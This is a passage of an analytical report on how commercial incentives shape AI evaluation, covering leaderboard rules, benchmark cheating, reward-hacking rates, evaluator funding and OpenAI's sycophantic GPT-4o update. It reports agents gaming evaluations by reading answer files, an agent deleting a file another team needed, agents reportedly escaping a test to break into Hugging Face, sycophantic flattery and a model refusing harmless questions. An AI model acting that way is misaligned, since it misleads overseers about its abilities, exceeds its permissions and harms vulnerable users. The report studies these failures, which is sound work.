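| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire models and has no quotas |
| Choose contests so as to reduce uncertainty in the rankings | Usually equal chances, with more contests for new and leading models |
| Disclose which models it has retired | Arena keeps a public list |

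Arena has also adopted measures that were not on the list. If it tested a model before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which reduces the effect of luck. A developer that launches a model on Arena ahead of its public release must confirm in writing that the Arena and public versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. A repeat of the Llama 4 episode would therefore break a clear rule. But a company can still test 27 variants and release the one voters like most.

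Arena now has a financial interest in these rules. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Since September 2025 it has sold evaluation services to customers that include AI developers. Private testing is similar to what they buy, so banning it would be expensive for Arena. But Arena also needs the public to trust its rankings, because nobody would pay for a rating that everyone ignored. This probably explains why it closed the loophole that had embarrassed it most.

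### What researchers gain from benchmarks

Pressure to do well on a few shared tests is older than chatbots. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traced which datasets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Within most research communities, papers increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Shared datasets let reviewers easily compare a new method with older ones, but a flaw in one popular dataset can mislead a whole field.

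For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences and noted how each justified its work. Performance, novelty and efficiency were among the most common reasons. Only 15 per cent of the papers connected their project to a social need, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm. Highly cited papers show what the field rewarded, but the researchers may have cared about other things and left them out because reviewers did not ask about them.

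Both studies describe the field before ChatGPT, and much of the most important work has since moved into companies that publish less. But the people who now build reward models and evaluations trained in this culture. Branford and Kraft argue that it persists because a record score brings a lab citations, downloads and public trust. They also argue that it can cause harm without anyone acting in bad faith, because each researcher who picks the standard benchmark is making a defensible choice.

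Many of these benchmarks may not measure what their names suggest. A "reasoning" benchmark, for example, might mostly test whether a model has seen similar puzzles. Branford and Kraft cite a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of the ability in question or gave none, and a little under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. A benchmark without that evidence may still be good, but a company quoting its score can't say how well the score reflects the ability.

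### What release reports leave out

A release report can mislead even when every score in it is accurate. Suppose two companies test equally good models on the same 12 benchmarks, and each model scores higher on six by luck. If each company reports only the six benchmarks its model won, each can truthfully publish a table in which its own model leads on every line. To detect this, a reader would need to know which tests a company ran and left out, and companies rarely disclose that.

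Companies also choose what counts as a success. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 23 cybersecurity tasks to 22 models and audited 1,518 records of their attempts. On average, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution or reading the answer from the testing system's files. Without those passes, the average fell to 26.1 per cent. Cheating had inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

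Kouremetis works for Dreadnode, a security company with an interest in showing that evaluation is hard. Earlier audits of a similar benchmark found far less cheating, in one case in only 0.3 per cent of the records, so the amount found may depend heavily on the tasks and on how hard the auditor looks. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave pass rates of nearly 100 per cent on that benchmark without an audit for cheating. A company reporting such scores gains little from an audit, which can only lower them or leave them unchanged.

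### One set of answers, several scores

The same answers to the same questions can make a model look almost perfect or rather unreliable, depending on the metric. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Eighteen models each answered every question six times.

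From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, the usual headline figure. They also estimated how often at least one of 16 answers would be right, and how often all 16 would be, if the model answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

| Model | Right on one try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
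| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on one try and averaged 86 per cent when all 16 answers had to be right. The best and worst models score almost the same in the middle column. A marketing department could quote 100 per cent for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but the last column is more useful to a customer who needs the same correct answer every time.

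The strictest metric isn't necessarily the most accurate, because it depends on how mistakes are distributed as well as how many there are. A model that was right 96.8 per cent of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would get all 16 answers right only 59 per cent of the time. Gemini 4 Neon did so 85.8 per cent of the time because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. People would also score lower on the strict metric. The human testers answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, and at that rate, a person whose mistakes were scattered would get 16 in a row right about 21 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people this way, so there is no human score to compare with the last column.

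The questions are also unusually hard for AI models. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it, so the results don't show how often models fail on everyday requests. Six of the seven models on the final panel came from Google or Anthropic and one came from OpenAI. If new models share the weaknesses of their developer's earlier models, the exam would be somewhat harder for Gemini and Claude than for GPT, which could account for part of OpenAI's lead.

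Scoring rules also affect results. Claude Opus 5.5 refused a few harmless questions, and Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures. Counting those refusals as correct, along with answers that ran out of space, would raise the model's strict score from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent. Each of these rules is defensible, so a company that could choose among them after seeing the results would have several honest ways to raise its score.

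### Cheating rates and their causes

Comparing different companies' models seems a natural way to study incentives, since the companies have different products and cultures. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan reported striking differences in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking because the agent satisfies the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

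| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Three of Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, although the company had the same executives and much the same commercial goals for all three. Something besides company-wide incentives must explain most of that range. The models differ in age and size, and probably in how their developers trained them and how many faults they had found in the training tasks. The differences between companies therefore don't establish that OpenAI and Anthropic reward their staff for honest models while the others reward them for high scores.

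How often a model cheats also depends on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In Kouremetis's experiment, a stern warning cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but it made four of the 22 models cheat more. Two companies could therefore swap places if Gray Swan changed its instructions or had the agents work in teams.

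Cheating is also hard to detect. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. If a judge misses subtle cheating, a more skilful model could score higher simply because it is harder to catch.

Low cheating rates don't rule out serious incidents either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A few months later, OpenAI's models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. The company may have fixed the problem by then, or the test may not include situations like that one.

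Commercial incentives could lead a company to reduce cheating by its models or to tolerate it. A company that sells coding agents loses customers when an agent deletes their files, so it has a financial reason to reduce cheating. A company that mainly wants high benchmark scores might tolerate some cheating because it raises those scores. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each company measured during training and what it did when it found a problem. They could also test one company's models before and after a change, such as making a low cheating rate a condition of launch.

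### Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath is the best-known case of a company paying for a benchmark used to test its own models. The research organisation Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write the problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. OpenAI's funding became public only then. Branford and Kraft recount that the two organisations had agreed not to disclose it until the announcement, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

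OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout that Epoch AI kept back. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and difficult benchmarks are expensive, so somebody has to pay for them. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they conclude that the arrangement undermines the very idea of evaluation. The secrecy did more damage than the money, because mathematicians who wrote problems and readers who saw the score couldn't take the funding into account.

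The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved about 10 per cent of the problems when Epoch AI tested it. The lower score had innocent explanations. OpenAI had probably let the earlier version run for much longer, the set of problems had changed, and the company had adjusted the released model to be faster and cheaper. Even so, as with Llama 4, the score that made the news came from a model that customers didn't get. Epoch AI published the lower score itself, which suggests that OpenAI's funding did not stop it from reporting results that embarrassed the company.

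Other evaluators have similar ties. *Humanity's First Exam* comes from Google, which used one Gemini model to grade the answers and others to make most of the pictures. Google still published results in which OpenAI's models took the top two places and its own largest model came fifth. Gray Swan sells security services to AI developers, and a changelog entry from December 2, 2026, mentions a "Meta credit" on its reward-hacking benchmark without explaining what Meta contributed.

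Unflattering results like these are some evidence of honesty, but they come only from evaluations that someone chose to publish. If a company paid for ten tests and released the three it liked, the public record would not show the other seven. Almost everything outsiders can learn from scores has this gap, and only a company's internal records can fill it.

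## The GPT-4o update and ChatGPT's usage targets

Outsiders know more about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 than about any other case in which a company chose between good scores and a warning from its own staff. None of the three main accounts comes from a wholly disinterested source. OpenAI published a postmortem on May 2, a week after the launch, when it needed to reassure users. The New York Times, which had sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously, because they feared losing their jobs. The Wall Street Journal, whose owner had signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024, published *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and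 fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), which reported on a memo that OpenAI's chief executive sent to staff in December 2025.

### How the update reached users

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to record how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial. Until then OpenAI had judged its work by how impressive a demonstration was, and some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure. Turley was then overseeing the next update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT.

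The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but the earlier example of a model correcting a user's mistake suggests how this could happen. In that example, training favours the correction as long as accuracy has more than 62.5 per cent of the weight. Suppose accuracy starts with 70 per cent and approval has the rest. If one team adds another approval signal worth a tenth of the existing total, accuracy's share falls to 64 per cent and training still favours the correction. If three teams each add such a signal, accuracy's share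 falls to 54 per cent and training favours the softer answer. Each team could test its own change alone and correctly find no harm. Not all of OpenAI's changes were reward signals, so the real mechanism was probably more complicated.

Engineers produced many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes. They kept a handful that scored highest on evaluations of intelligence and safety, then gave these to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told the Times.

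The model-behaviour team then tried HH. According to one of its members, the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI's evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but it had no test that could back up this impression, because none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company hadn't yet made that work part of the launch process.

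OpenAI says it then had to choose between positive test results and the subjective impressions of a few expert testers. It launched HH, the GPT-4o update, because the users who tried it had liked it. A week later, OpenAI said this had been "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In more worrying answers, it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

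That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI told users that it gave more balanced answers, which was true compared with HH. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because that would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

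GG probably affected users more than HH did. HH was the default for a few days, while GPT-4o remained the default until August. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose case is among the best known, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before most users had HH. It is unclear from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

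If OpenAI introduced the new thumbs signal in the April update, the signal can't have caused the flattery in GG, the March version. Something else must have contributed, such as raters who enjoyed agreement, earlier A/B tests that favoured friendlier versions, or user feedback that entered training in another form. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the affair, offers some support for the last of these. It describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as something OpenAI uses to teach its models, without calling them new.

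### Where the three accounts differ

All three accounts agree that training on users' reactions helped make GPT-4o more flattering. They aren't three independent confirmations, because the newspapers published months after OpenAI had named the thumbs signal. They also give the signal different importance:

- In its postmortem, OpenAI lists it as one of several changes that may each have played a part.
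- Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI found a single culprit, which was that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked.
- Schechner and colleagues describe a broader shift towards training on one-click feedback from users instead of professional evaluations of the chatbot's answers.

The Journal reports that this approach was called "local user preference optimization". According to Schechner and colleagues, it significantly increased engagement, as shown on internal dashboards that tracked daily active users. If the shift began before April, it could also explain why GG flattered people.

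The most important difference between OpenAI's postmortem and the Times's account concerns what users did during the A/B test. OpenAI wrote that users seemed to like the model. It listed usage patterns among the things such tests measure, but did not give the results. The Times's sources added that users came back more often with HH. These statements can both be true, but they suggest different motives. A company that launches a model because people like it may simply be trying to please them, but if it also does so because they return more often, it is serving a business goal. OpenAI did not say in the postmortem whether return visits influenced its decision to launch.

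The accounts also seem to conflict over what staff warned about. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to the Times, the model-behaviour team had a Slack channel devoted to sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate, since the team may have discussed sycophancy on Slack but reported only an odd tone in its formal feedback. The difference matters because a manager could more easily justify ignoring unease about tone than a warning about behaviour that the company's own Model Spec discourages. Dated messages from the Slack channel would probably settle the question.

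### Usage goals after the rollback

OpenAI promised to change how it approves launches and to rebalance its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Whether the new weighting helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more willing to use an AI again, so a long-term measure based on return visits could reward flattery, just as clicks can.

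In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. The release is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor, because a company that cared only about users' approval would have had little reason to make its model less agreeable.

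Pressure to increase usage soon returned. In October Turley declared a "code orange" and told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That month Altman said the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues. By late November users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, including "friendly".

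The number of daily users is roughly the number of weekly users multiplied by the average number of days a week they visit, divided by seven. OpenAI could therefore reach its goal by attracting 5 per cent more weekly users, or by getting the same users to visit on 3.15 days a week instead of 3. A faster, more accurate or more flattering model might achieve either. Growth from any of these would count equally towards the reported goal, but the goal alone doesn't show that anyone changed a reward signal to meet it.

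OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is reasonable, since people stop using products that don't help them, but return visits alone don't show whether a chatbot is useful or whether a lonely person has become dependent on it.

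OpenAI had evidence of this problem before it set the October goal. In late 2024 its researchers and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have been the cause, because people who are already unhappy may turn to a chatbot more. Even so, the finding gave OpenAI a reason not to treat more frequent use as a sign that users were better off.

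In early December Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. Newsday reported that he wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personalised. To free up staff, OpenAI would pause side projects such as its Sora video generator for eight weeks. It would also delay its advertising plans, according to Fortune (2025). That delay postponed revenue, so the code red wasn't an attempt to make as much money as possible that winter. In the longer run, advertising strengthens the incentive to increase use, because advertisers pay for attention, while subscribers pay the same monthly fee however long their conversations last.

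Altman's memo also told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues interpret this as a call to rely more heavily on the kind of data that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of using this data and could now get the benefits. "Better use" could also mean more careful use, such as removing clicks that reward flattery. Either way, the instruction came from the chief executive and directly concerned training data, which makes it the clearest public link between competitive pressure and what a model learns. The Journal also reported that executives had overruled staff who wanted to release a new model later. This is evidence of deadline pressure, but not of any particular flaw in the model.

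OpenAI missed its target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It had about 800 million that autumn. It also missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026. These misses mattered because investors had valued OpenAI at about 35 times its annual revenue, which makes sense only if the company keeps growing quickly. According to DT Next's *High-wire act*, its valuation had reached $852 billion on revenue of about $24 billion a year.

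But a missed target doesn't always push a company towards flattery. OpenAI fell short on sales after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among business customers, who notice when code fails. Competing for them gives OpenAI a reason to reward accuracy. Bloomberg also mentions that OpenAI had trouble keeping subscribers, which could encourage flattery if many of those who left had found the newer models cold.

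### What the lawsuits allege

Several US states have since accused OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable for commercial reasons. Florida sued on June 1, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking regardless of the truth, because this brings the company more usage, more training data and a higher market value.

The same month, as OpenAI prepared to go public, a coalition of 42 states demanded records on advertising, user engagement and sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). OpenAI said it took the states' concerns seriously and would respond "constructively", Fortune (2026) reported. Texas has separately sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over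 ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged people to trust it and spend more time with it, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states filed separately but share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight suits therefore count as one set of allegations, not eight independent investigations.

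So far these suits have added little direct evidence about how OpenAI trains its models. In the passages on sycophancy, Florida relies on press reports and published studies. Apart from OpenAI's public statements, it makes its allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a party believes but does not know firsthand. Florida calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who spoke to people who worked on the updates, describe the harm to some users' mental health as inadvertent.

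Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. The ratio is hard to interpret because yes is the right answer to many questions. In a more specific case, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Florida alleges that ChatGPT then told him he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and that he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of their exchanges and flattered him in 91 per cent. If Florida's account is right, flattery led to a sale in this conversation, but that doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI trained the model to make sales.

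Litigation can make internal records public. Florida quotes entries from around 2017 in the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One entry about becoming a for-profit company reads "Making the money for us sounds great and all." The entries predate ChatGPT by years and have no bearing on any reward signal. More useful records would include the weights on the April signals, the full A/B results for HH and the notes of the meeting that approved it. The states' demand for records on engagement and sycophancy could produce some of these.

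OpenAI replies that it has built safeguards for teenagers, reminds people to take breaks and consults outside experts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are reassuring about typical use, but an average can hide a small group of heavy users. If 95 per cent of teenagers spent nine minutes a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent two hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

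### Incentive or ignorance

OpenAI made several decisions that affected how much ChatGPT flattered people, and it knew more each time.

| Decision | What people at OpenAI knew | What the company stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Add the thumbs signal, spring 2025 | Models can learn to seek approval, but nobody had measured how far this signal would push GPT-4o | Answers that users liked better |
| Launch HH, April 2025 | Users liked HH, and the model-behaviour team thought it felt off | An update that brought people back more often |
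| Return to GG, April 2025 | The last couple of updates had been too sycophantic | Better maths, science and coding |
| Release GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-4o had harmed some vulnerable users | A safer product and less criticism, at some risk to usage |
| Ask for better use of user signals, December 2025 | User feedback had helped cause the April failure | More daily users |

Ignorance plausibly explains the first decision. Clicks are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI says that people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this use was not a primary focus at the time.

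But OpenAI knew the general risk existed. In 2021 a researcher had described models that pursue approval above all else, and in 2022 Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy. In 2020 OpenAI's staff had argued over whether to let Replika, an app for creating AI friends, use the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, before the HH launch, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked several senior colleagues to look into them.

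Measurement was not the main obstacle either. Anthropic's test shows that a company could check for sycophancy, and OpenAI was already working on a test of its own. OpenAI could also have looked for rarer harms. After GPT-5's release, its staff estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though chatbots may have played no part in many of these cases. If a new model doubled that rate and staff could recognise the signs reliably, an A/B test would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, easily enough for such a test. But at the time, OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

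The remaining explanation is OpenAI's priorities, and commercial pressure is only one possible reason for them. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, so OpenAI's safety staff may have been worried about other dangers. Incentives could still have played a part, because a sycophancy test might have delayed a popular update with little benefit to the product team.

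The decision to launch HH is better evidence of incentives, because someone objected. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes". But managers may have launched it because they wanted the extra return visits, or because they trusted a metric from thousands of users over the impressions of a few colleagues. Kerr's first explanation for bad rewards, that managers like simple numbers, would apply even in a company with no growth target. A case where OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and a metric with no commercial value would help distinguish the two motives.

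OpenAI's quick withdrawal of HH fits an honest mistake, but users were mocking the model in public, so a company that cared only about its business would have withdrawn it too. GG is more informative because its flattery caused less of an outcry. OpenAI accepted some sycophancy in GG in exchange for gains in maths, science and coding. Those gains help users as well as the company, so the trade-off wasn't simply greedy.

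The episode shows that a company can train a model on users' approval, select it for that approval and launch it despite its own experts' doubts. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Outsiders learned about HH because its flattery was absurd, and a slightly less flattering version might have passed the same tests without anyone writing about it. Staff at OpenAI or elsewhere may also have objected to other launches and got their way, which would leave almost no public trace. Nobody can test whether OpenAI would still have chosen HH in April 2025 without the return-visit metric.

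When OpenAI decided in December to rely more on user signals, Altman already knew that they could produce flattery, and he apparently believed that the company could now control it. He may have been right, since OpenAI had by then released a less agreeable model and begun checking conversations for signs of distress. But he was also trying to stop Google from taking ChatGPT's users, which gave him strong reasons to want this to be true.

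## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

The GPT-4o episode is one case at one company. Researchers have also interviewed and surveyed people who build and evaluate AI systems to learn how teams usually choose their metrics. Most of these people build products on other companies' models or review their colleagues' products, and do not design reward models. Their answers are direct evidence of how deadlines and targets affect product metrics, but only indirect evidence about reward signals.

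Three groups of researchers asked practitioners about evaluation. Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, questioned people who worked on text-generating systems before ChatGPT. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, questioned Microsoft staff who were adding language models to the company's products. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed people at organisations ranging from tiny startups to large corporations.

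Other studies covered responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, safety, transparency and similar concerns. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) report interviews mostly with people who do this work. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) focuses on product managers.

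| Study | Who took part | How researchers found them | What they asked about | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 interviewees, 61 survey respondents | Referrals, emails, social media | Goals and methods of evaluation | About half were academics |
| Nahar and colleagues | 26 interviewees, 332 survey respondents | Internal channels, referrals, emails to 12,878 staff | Problems with language models and ways round them | One company, response rate under 3% |
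| van der Maden and colleagues | 19 interviewees | Professional networks, social media, conferences | How they evaluate and what gets in the way | Probably drew people already interested in evaluation |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 interviewees at 19 organisations | Referrals | What helps or hinders responsible-AI work | Interviews date from 2019, and only 11 were recorded |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 interviewees | Direct approaches to over 150 people, referrals | Barriers to putting AI ethics into practice | Most people approached did not take part |
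| Smith and colleagues | 25 interviewees, 303 survey respondents | A technology company's call for volunteers, referrals, a paid survey site | What helps or hinders responsible use of generative AI | Google funded it, and the survey covered many industries |

### How teams pick a metric

Twelve of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed said they began with "vibe checks" like those at OpenAI. Some people make these checks fairly systematic. A designer working on a creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters and marked the results in a huge spreadsheet, but still described the method as based on vibes. A researcher on an educational product turned his likes and dislikes into a list of criteria for later tests.

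When teams move to a formal metric, they often choose one that colleagues will understand. One data scientist chose the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy into one number, because separate figures confused people. At another company, designers, engineers and product managers found in a meeting that they had been talking about different things. They settled on groundedness, meaning whether the customer's documents support the chatbot's answer, because it was the option they were "rejecting the least". Choosing a metric this way can produce a poor proxy even without a commercial motive. For example, a chatbot could score perfectly on groundedness by quoting a passage that doesn't answer the question.

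At Microsoft, 46.5 per cent of respondents agreed that teams tended to choose metrics ad hoc, and 31.2 per cent agreed that many teams used common metrics without considering whether they suited the product. Nahar and colleagues directed only 182 of the 332 respondents to the questions on language models, so these percentages come from at most 182 people. Because so few people replied to the nearly 13,000 emails, the percentages could also be far off if frustrated staff were more willing to answer.

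Ad hoc choices can still be careful ones. In the same survey, 57 per cent had developed custom metrics by consulting experts and revising repeatedly, and nearly all of them found this useful. Convenience also influences choices. About half had used a language model to judge outputs, and some teams used one even to check the syntax of code, which an ordinary program can do more reliably.

Once a feature is live, almost all the Microsoft interviewees rely mainly on whether customers notice it, try it and keep what it produces. These measures serve the company and the customer equally well as long as people keep only good output, but someone who overlooks an invented figure on a slide will keep that too. Thumbs-up ratings don't solve this problem, because few people click. An interviewee in van der Maden and colleagues' study, who worked on legal research, said that a thumbs-down doesn't show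 which of several serious errors the tool has made.

Publication norms also influence the choice. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, reporting results in a paper was one goal of evaluation for 77 per cent of respondents, though not necessarily the main one, as van der Maden and colleagues describe it. The share was 90 per cent among academics and 63 per cent among other respondents. One interviewee complained that reviewers cared only about how many benchmarks a paper covered, not whether the model was biased. When respondents ranked what guided their evaluations, 55 per cent put existing standards and practices in their top three, and 29 per cent put performance in real use.

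These answers support a mild version of the incentive explanation. Using a familiar metric makes a paper easier to compare with earlier work and easier to publish, whether or not the researcher believes the metric is good. Of the respondents, 85 per cent always or often used automatic metrics, but only half agreed that these metrics were a reliable way to assess such systems.

### Results that nobody acts on

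Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, often for technical reasons. When a young Black woman told one team that its chatbot sounded patronising, the team believed her but couldn't tell whether to change the instructions, the persona or the length of the answers. A low score can be just as hard to act on, because the fault may lie in the model, the prompt or the system that fetches documents.

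Other accounts are harder to explain by a lack of tools. One interviewee asked whether her company would withdraw a product that scored badly, and nobody answered. The best commitment she got was to "monitor for trends", and she suspected that colleagues might ignore results they disliked. Another said that when he reported problems late in development, teams launched anyway and promised to deal with them later. Engineers can decide how serious a fault must be to delay a launch even if they don't know how to fix it. But a team with no experience of a new score may not know what a result of 0.5 means.

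Ten interviewees also said they had to argue for evaluation. A designer of voice systems for vehicles explained that early projects compete for money inside the company, so user tests matter only as far as they help a project win funding. That gives teams a reason to run tests they expect to pass. The designer's account is one of the clearest descriptions in these interviews of an incentive affecting what gets measured.

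### Launch dates and promotions

Responsible-AI staff describe stronger pressure. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees most commonly reported that their employers judged them on work that generates revenue. Those on product teams had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or customer churn. Short development schedules discouraged measuring long-term effects, and performance reviews did not count responsible-AI work, which 11 of the 26 interviewees did on top of their official jobs.

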